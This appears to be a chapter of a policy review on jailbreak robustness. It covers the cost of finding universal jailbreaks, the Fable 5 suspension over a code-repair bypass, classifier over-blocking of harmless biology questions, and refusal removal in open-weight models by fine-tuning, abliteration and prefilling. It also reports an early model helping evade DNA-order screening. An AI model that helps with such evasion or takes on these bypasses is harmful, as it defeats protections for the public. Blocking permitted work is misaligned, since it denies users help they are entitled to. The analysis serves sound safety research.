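The results by topic support AISI's view that targeted investment matters. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. Biology was also the only topic on which all four services blocked most plain requests before the model wrote anything. Google's service stopped at least 97% of the biology requests in this way, but at most 3% on any other topic. SpaceXAI's stopped over 80% of the biology requests and none about explosives or hacking.

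OpenAI's filter in front of the model blocked hardly any of the plain chemistry requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every chemistry jailbreak. The model's trained refusals or later checks must have stopped those jailbreaks.

Robustness can also improve on one topic without improving on others. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. On the other four topics, the expert found about as many jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

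The biology result needs some caution because the researchers used automated graders that missed some successful answers. When checked against human judgements of 600 answers, the graders rarely counted a failure as a success, but they missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, which is below the threshold. The misses can't have been that even, because ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold. Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in hacking, where the graders missed 11% of successes.

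Grading errors are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The human reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen attempts against two earlier models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The headline costs are simple averages:

**average cost = total spent on attempts / universal jailbreaks found**

Multiplying back gives a total of about $3,700 for the 63 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for the 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

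An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and the average treats ten small variations on one idea as ten separate finds. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a combination works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on more, up to 103 in all, and stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected cost is

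**cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R**

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen. Every combination takes eight attempts, and those that pass take another 95, so the part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination.

V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both the screen and the full test. If V is 1,000 and W is 20, the attacker will go through 50 combinations on average before one passes.

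R corrects for duplicates. The researchers compare every pair of successful combinations by the share of techniques they have in common. R is 1 if the successes have nothing in common, and 10 if ten equally good jailbreaks all use the same idea, because the attacker then has only one thing to find.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on only 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the better one:

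**[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6**

Rounding up gives 103.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, W is 20 out of 1,000, and R is 2. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per combination on average, goes through 100 combinations, and spends about $64. Skipping the screen and running all 103 attempts on every combination would cost about $515.

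With the real data, this method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the topic and excluding biology. Without the screen, the costs are $719 to $954 and $1,900 to $6,200, respectively. Changing the other assumptions changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

The two methods can give different answers about which topic has the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the average cost for hacking on Grok 4.5, the lowest of any topic. By the first-jailbreak method, hacking costs $206, the highest of any topic for which the random search found a jailbreak. One likely reason is that many of the hacking jailbreaks were closely related, which lowers the average but doesn't make the first one easier to find. The post also describes the $58 attack as working on every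 topic, although the technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

When the search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers replace W with the largest value that would still be consistent with finding nothing. Suppose a fraction p of all combinations are universal. The chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives

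**pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3**

After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations are universal. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 334 on average to find one, which would cost about $14,200 with the study's prices and test sizes.

This $14,200 lower bound mostly reflects how many combinations the researchers tried. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on every topic, so it can't show which has stronger safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have the same bound for biology. If the researchers had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would have been ten times higher for the same models. The true cost could be slightly above $14,200, or no combination in the pool might work.

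It is also a bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could need fewer attempts. If 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

### What the price leaves out

The leaderboard covers only attacks written in advance. It leaves out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and use its responses to improve the next attempt. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well against the strongest models, but running one for every combination and request would have cost too much. In February 2026, researchers at AISI published an automated adaptive attack, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also triggered many blocks, which a provider could notice.

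The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore compatible with AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested by the end of 2025. FAR.AI measured resistance to low-effort, widely available methods, while AISI's experts could spend hours inventing new ones for a particular target. FAR.AI's random search is closer to what a novice would do with techniques copied from a forum, and AISI's testing is closer to what a well-funded group could do.

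The $58 price is also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which tests and grades attempts automatically. It covers what the provider charges for each attempt, but not the time needed to build the software, the skill needed to judge the answers, or the cost of replacing banned accounts. It is therefore too low for someone starting from nothing, though it may be too high for an expert who already knows which techniques work.

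A larger problem is that someone only has to find a jailbreak once. After that, each use takes about as much effort as an ordinary request, and the finder can give or sell the method to others. If a group spent $14,200 finding a universal jailbreak and shared it with 1,000 people, the search would have cost $14.20 per person. A provider can limit this by discovering and blocking the jailbreak, so the protection depends partly on how quickly the provider does this, which the leaderboard didn't measure.

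The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Their graders required specific, usable instructions that addressed the request, but a confident, incorrect procedure could meet that standard. The tests used ordinary conversations with fixed messages, so they don't show how the models would behave as agents carrying out long tasks with software tools.

These gaps affect the dollar amounts more than the comparison between models. All four models faced the same techniques, and differences in grading or accuracy are too small to explain the difference between 385 successes and none. Timm and colleagues also note that the defences they recommend, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, are publicly documented and already in use at other companies. Bypassing the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least, was cheap in July 2026 even though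 existing defences could have made it more expensive.

### The models of late 2026

All four companies keep changing their safeguards, so any ranking soon goes out of date. The July results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the newer evidence about OpenAI's models comes from tests whose results can't be compared with the leaderboard's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but FAR.AI attacked the complete service, where classifiers can stop an answer even if the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI presents its results as a gain from new training of the model itself, so its tests may measure only the model's own refusals. They may also contain harder attacks.

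Even when a defence blocks 91.5% of new jailbreaks, a persistent attacker may still succeed. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't independent, since one defence often defeats many similar attacks. Other layers of defence would also stop some of the answers, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account.

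Robustness can decline with a new version. OpenAI admitted that it changed when both new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to Mowshowitz's review of the company's safety documentation, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz judges that the change partly mitigated the problem.

An outside test found a related weakness before the November release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task in which an agent tries to evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion, even though the same help could work for the dangerous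 sequence.

After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all from the start. The requests didn't use jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to bypass the released model's safeguards. It does show that one safeguard can hide the failure of another, because users of the complete service would have seen every request refused even though the earlier model would have complied with almost every request from anyone who got past the classifiers.

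A separate government test, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), measures what an attacker could gain from completely bypassing the models' safeguards, not how easily someone could do so. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it. The potential gain from a bypass and the effort it requires have both grown.

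## How serious is one jailbreak, and what does stricter blocking cost?

Two jailbreaks of the same model can give an attacker very different amounts of help, though testers often count them as if they were equal. In June 2026, a dispute over how much help one jailbreak gave took Anthropic's most capable public model offline for 19 days.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations, mainly companies that defend important software, through the Project Glasswing programme, while everyone else got Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than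 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got past part of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their unpublished report at Anthropic's request, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 some programs with publicly known flaws and others with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it, and the repairs revealed where the flaws were. The researchers then took several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws.

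*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about this, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary on 11 June. Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

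On 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. That afternoon the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

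Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, trained to block the technique Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

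### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government was mainly concerned about the model underneath the safeguards. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release because of their hacking skills, and Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards added. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could exploit the two models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

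Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Sacks considers a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said the administration had acted reluctantly and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem.

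Trust was already low. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier, the White House had learned that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation that officials linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side says it removed the access when the government asked.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

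Anthropic's account differs on nearly every point. A source close to the company told reporters that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the findings as a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

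The two sides disagree about what the jailbreaking unlocked as well as about policy. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Moussouris describes a much more modest result. Her account is better evidence because it explains what the researchers did, while the officials gave no technical details. But it covers only Amazon's report, which Anthropic chose her to review.

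The way the dispute ended doesn't show who was right, because the government had promised to lift the order after a fix and would also have had good reason to lift it if the bypass had never been serious.

Herrera and Nolan add that officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No company could have met that demand. AISI had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Fable 5, which resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's prepared attacks that summer, was already among the hardest to break.

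### What was the refusal worth?

Anthropic gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the same flaws. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

For these tasks, the chance of substitution in the formula for harm averted was close to 1, so refusing them would have prevented almost no harm even if nobody could bypass the refusal. Kimi K2.7 is an especially important substitute because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Fable 5's design also weakened the refusal, because Anthropic's apps sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work.

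But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were either already public or planted for the test. Mythos-class models are dangerous mainly because they can find unknown flaws and combine them into an attack. If someone had used Amazon's technique on a popular program with an undiscovered flaw that only Fable 5 could find, the request would have looked much the same to a classifier. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on complex, realistic hacking tasks before the launch, which is somewhat reassuring, but it has not reported testing this technique on hard, unknown flaws.

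Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms it raised. A model that finds a flaw on the first try would be far more useful to an attacker scanning thousands of programs than one that finds it once in fifty tries. The weaker models' results are therefore better evidence for Anthropic's claim that the answers in the report were harmless than for a claim that the technique was harmless.

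The government's argument has a different weakness. It was about everything the model could do without safeguards, but a bypass that unlocks one ability doesn't necessarily unlock the rest.

### Four criteria for grading a jailbreak

When the government issued its order, the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

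The level depends on four criteria. The table applies them to Amazon's bypass, using Anthropic's evidence, and to an invented universal jailbreak. In the invented case, a specialist spends three months finding a method that makes a model write working attacks on unknown flaws in almost any software. The method works on the first or second try, and the specialist tells only the model's developer.

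| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that goes further beyond the tools attackers already have | None, since weaker models gave the same help | Highest |
| Breadth | More targets and kinds of attack that the same technique works on | Limited: several flaws, but one kind of task | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Less effort and skill needed to turn the technique into an attack | Mixed: a simple request, then manual steps | High |
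| Discoverability | An easier way for attackers to learn the technique | High: ordinary wording, widely reported | Lowest, unless it leaks |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass gets that rating. If the bypass had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, as officials said it did, it would have scored near the top for capability gain and breadth, and the press coverage would have made it more dangerous still. The June dispute is therefore almost entirely about the first two rows.

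For other jailbreaks, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. The option to raise it is useful for the invented jailbreak, whose total is lower because it is secret, even though one leak could give many people access to it.

Capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same answer today scores zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. Measuring gain against current knowledge is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but over many years it has the same weakness as judging each new open-weight model against the last.

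The scale may also underrate help for beginners, because capability gain depends largely on whether an answer would speed up experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of novices do what experts already can might score low, even though it could greatly increase the number of attacks.

A larger concern is who grades the jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity and often use rules that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the shared scale, but want an independent organisation to receive and grade reports and tell every affected company. After the suspension, Anthropic opened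 a reporting channel for hacking jailbreaks that doesn't require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement, though its programme for biological and chemical weapons still does.

Anthropic already uses the scale's terms for newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", though testers may have found one at the level below.

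### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. Pliny said a method using several AI agents had drawn out useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and what appeared to be the model's hidden instructions.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said Pliny had got the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

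Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic reserves the term for methods that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with serious harm. A broader definition also includes persuading the model to answer something it should have refused, even if the answer is of little use. The classifiers Anthropic described at launch did not cover psychological manipulation, so the model's own refusals probably mattered most in that area.

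The claim that the answers were harmless is harder to assess because Anthropic was describing its own product. On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and described the reported jailbreaks as minor. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results, but FAR.AI did not test Pliny's method.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a disguised harmful request is likely to look similar. It calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier may then get requests in the margin through, but not dangerous ones.

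Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing exploits. They also block many low-risk requests, including searches for flaws that other models could find. They are meant to allow clearly defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, but sometimes block it by mistake. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass gave access only to work in the low-risk group.

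Widening the margin can sharply increase the number of harmless requests blocked, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of them and blocks 1,000 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and blocks 30,000 harmless requests. The wide margin therefore blocks about 3,200 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. If nine in ten of the people it stopped could get the same help elsewhere, it would block about 32,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one whose sender couldn't get that help elsewhere.

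That trade-off could still be worth making if the harm were a pandemic, but it would be a very bad one for the flaws in Amazon's report.

### Who gets blocked

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes outside tests that found much higher rates in some subjects. In ten tests of economically useful work run by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

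These figures measure different things, and some of the blocked questions may have been sensitive. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, used ordinary exam questions:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
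| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain 15 blocks out of 15. The classifier was clearly reacting to biology in general rather than to dangerous biology specifically. Fable 5 blocked none of the computer security questions, but this is only limited reassurance, because exam questions test knowledge and the hacking classifier seems to respond mostly to practical work with code.

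An average over all sessions doesn't show this concentration. A biology teacher could see a block in almost every session, even if someone who uses Fable 5 for accounting never sees one. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that the model switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, even after a message such as "Hello", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

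Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. In August it rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content with expert advice, then retrained it. Anthropic reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still switched, so Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" blocks harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many more it now misses.

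Over-refusal slows biologists down, but in security it can also help attackers, because defenders may leave flaws open for longer. Moussouris argued that nobody can remove the ability Amazon used without making the model worse at repairing code. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls. They wrote that Fable 5's protections had been so aggressive that people in the field joked about them on launch day. The day after the model came back with its stricter classifier, Moussouris wrote that it was still slowing defenders down.

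Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, which lets every user search source code for flaws, most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do. This suggests that Anthropic soon decided it could do without the refusal at the centre of the June dispute. Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards have a wider margin than Fable 5's because the model is more capable, yet Anthropic says they wrongly block less than Fable 5's did at launch. Better classifiers can evidently reduce wrongful blocking even when safeguards are more cautious.

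### Rerouting to a weaker model

A blocked user loses less if another model answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but at 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Rerouting seems to lower performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, though the second group may have been harder.

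Switching to the weaker model also helps malicious users, who still get everything that model can do. The safeguard withholds only the difference between the two models. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with rerouting performed about as well at hacking as Opus 4.8, which was well behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits, though CyberScoop still called Opus 4.8's abilities in this area impressive. The fallback model also improves over time. By August it was Opus 5, so a blocked user could get more help than in June.

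Rerouting works well when only the strongest model has the dangerous ability. If the weaker model has it too, as with the flaws in Amazon's report, the classifier adds inconvenience and very little protection.

### Partial answers

OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's earlier safety training mostly taught models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that evaluates the answer instead. It rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules and penalizes unsafe content more heavily the more severe it is. If asked how a dangerous chemical reaction works, the model might explain the general principle and the safety precautions but leave out quantities and conditions.

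Safe completions suit requests whose purpose is unclear, because the model doesn't have to classify the user as a student or an attacker. OpenAI reported that they made GPT-5 more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe.

Partial answers work only if the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part. This is often possible in chemistry, where a student may need the principle but not the recipe. It is harder when a defender needs the exact repair for a program, because the repair shows where the flaw is. A patient attacker can also collect harmless-looking parts over many conversations, as in the treasure hunt described earlier.

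The model can also misidentify which part of a request is dangerous. In SecureBio's test involving checks on DNA orders, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes withheld the dangerous sequence but still helped evade the checks.

### Vetted access

Rerouting and partial answers both leave a professional defender without the full ability of the strongest model. Mythos 5 gives that ability to organisations Anthropic has checked, because Anthropic lifts the hacking safeguards for them. Checking who the user is addresses the problem of identical requests from different people. Anthropic has since opened a similar verification programme for life scientists, and in September it said one for security professionals would follow soon.

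Vetting shifts the burden of stricter blocking to people who can't get access. Large companies were the first to receive Mythos, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need it just as much. Vetting also didn't protect the defenders in Project Glasswing from the June order, which cut them off along with everyone else.

Giving more organisations access to Mythos helps more defenders but creates more ways for that access to leak. Project Glasswing began with 12 launch partners and soon added about 40 more companies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, which officials approved, and then told the officials it had added about 50 more, according to Herrera and Nolan. Outsiders had already used information from a data breach to access an earlier version of Mythos in April, Tom's Hardware reported.

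Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 6% with 12 organisations and about 63% with 200. Monitoring could make each leak shorter and less harmful. A provider could keep the list at 12 to avoid leaks, but that would leave nearly every defender with the public model and its safety margin.

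## Can refusals survive in a model whose weights are public?

Anthropic can decide which organisations use Mythos 5 because it runs the model itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, the only protection left in each copy is its trained refusals, which the copy's owner can change.

In tests so far, refusals have rarely survived deliberate attempts to remove them, and removing them has reduced models' abilities only slightly. Some developers have therefore tried to train models that lack dangerous abilities, which seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for hacking.

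### Three ways to lose a refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples. Anyone who has the weights can train it further on examples that teach the opposite, such as harmful requests paired with helpful answers. A few dozen examples can be enough, because the model already has the knowledge and only has to learn to stop refusing. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it retrains the model for a harmless purpose.

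Abliteration removes refusals without any new training. As a model reads a request, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models. In each model they found one direction that controlled much of its refusing. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

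If x is the model's activity and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, then removing the direction gives

**x′ = x − (x · r) r**

In a two-dimensional example, suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 10). The activity along r is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11, and subtracting 11 times r from x leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no activity along r. This removes one of only two dimensions, but a real model has thousands, which helps explain why its other abilities mostly survive. Abliteration makes the change permanent by editing the parameters so that the model can no longer produce activity along r.

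One direction probably matters for such varied harmful requests because safety training rewards nearly the same response, a polite refusal, to questions about bombs, fraud and viruses. Removing that direction could therefore stop refusals on all these topics, even if the model still recognizes the requests as harmful.

The remaining method is to write the first few words of the model's answer for it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects those words, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Anyone who runs their own copy can use this method, and some hosting services also allow it. It changes no parameters, so the model loses none of its underlying ability.

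All three methods raise b, the chance of bypass in the formula for harm averted, and making the model refuse more often doesn't lower it.

### Twenty-one models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested nine ways of altering 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Two of the methods used only harmless training data, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident.

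For each combination of model and method, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They accepted a result only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that began at 50%, for example, had to stay at 45% or above. An automated grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

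Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the nine methods. Among ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and the averages across all the malicious methods ranged from 0.82 to 0.85. The averages are so close to the worst scores that an attacker would hardly need to search for the best method.

Harmless training did less damage, but it did some. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after harmless training, compared with 0.85 after the malicious methods.

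Hossain and colleagues also compared finished models with earlier versions from before developers trained them to follow instructions and act as assistants. After tampering, meaning deliberate changes to a model's parameters, the finished Qwen models were usually slightly less harmful than the earlier versions. Llama models showed the opposite pattern, apparently because the finished versions wrote better answers, not because they refused less. Ordinary training before release therefore had no consistent effect on how well safeguards survived tampering.

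University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. That is a little misleading, because none had more than 8 billion parameters and five were research versions that other teams had hardened against attack. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are hundreds of times larger. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials on two bigger models. After one kind of harmful training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller version. With another method, Qwen3-32B did about as badly as the smaller version. These results show no sign that size protects a model, but two models are too few to settle the question.

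The grader based the harm scores on how specific and convincing an answer was, not on whether it was correct. Many of the test requests also concern ordinary crime, so a high score shows that the refusals are gone but not that the model could help someone build a weapon. Models with higher harm scores tended to score higher on a separate set of questions about weapons and hacking, but the correlation was only moderately strong (0.66).

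### What removal costs in ability

The study's 10% limit is the most ability the researchers allowed a model to lose, so the typical loss may be smaller. They set the limit because removing refusals carelessly can ruin a model. When they looked only for the most harmful-sounding answers, one kind of training cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model agrees to almost anything, but its help is much less useful.

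An attacker can avoid this as the researchers did, by trying several settings and testing each result. Abliteration may cost even less, because it needs less computing power than further training. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that it also preserved the quality of answers to harmless questions better than further training did.

The loss of ability is therefore a real obstacle for a careless amateur who alters a model alone, but a much smaller one for anyone who downloads a copy that someone more careful has already altered and tested.

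### The safety gap

Losing the same refusals matters more in a model that knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues put a number on this by multiplying two measurements. Accuracy, A, is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or hacking. Compliance, C, is the share of openly harmful requests it agrees to answer. They call the product the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the increase in that product when someone removes the safeguards:

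**safety gap = (A after × C after) − (A before × C before)**

The example below uses invented numbers for a small and a large model. In it, removing the safeguards lowers each model's accuracy by a twentieth.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 40%, 38% | 80%, 76% |
| Compliance, before and after | 10%, 90% | 5%, 90% |
| Effective dangerous capability before | 4% | 4% |
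| Effective dangerous capability after | 34.2% | 68.4% |
| **Safety gap** | **30.2 points** | **64.4 points** |

A developer who tested only the unaltered models would rate them equally safe, even though the large model has twice the effective dangerous capability of the small one once refusals are removed.

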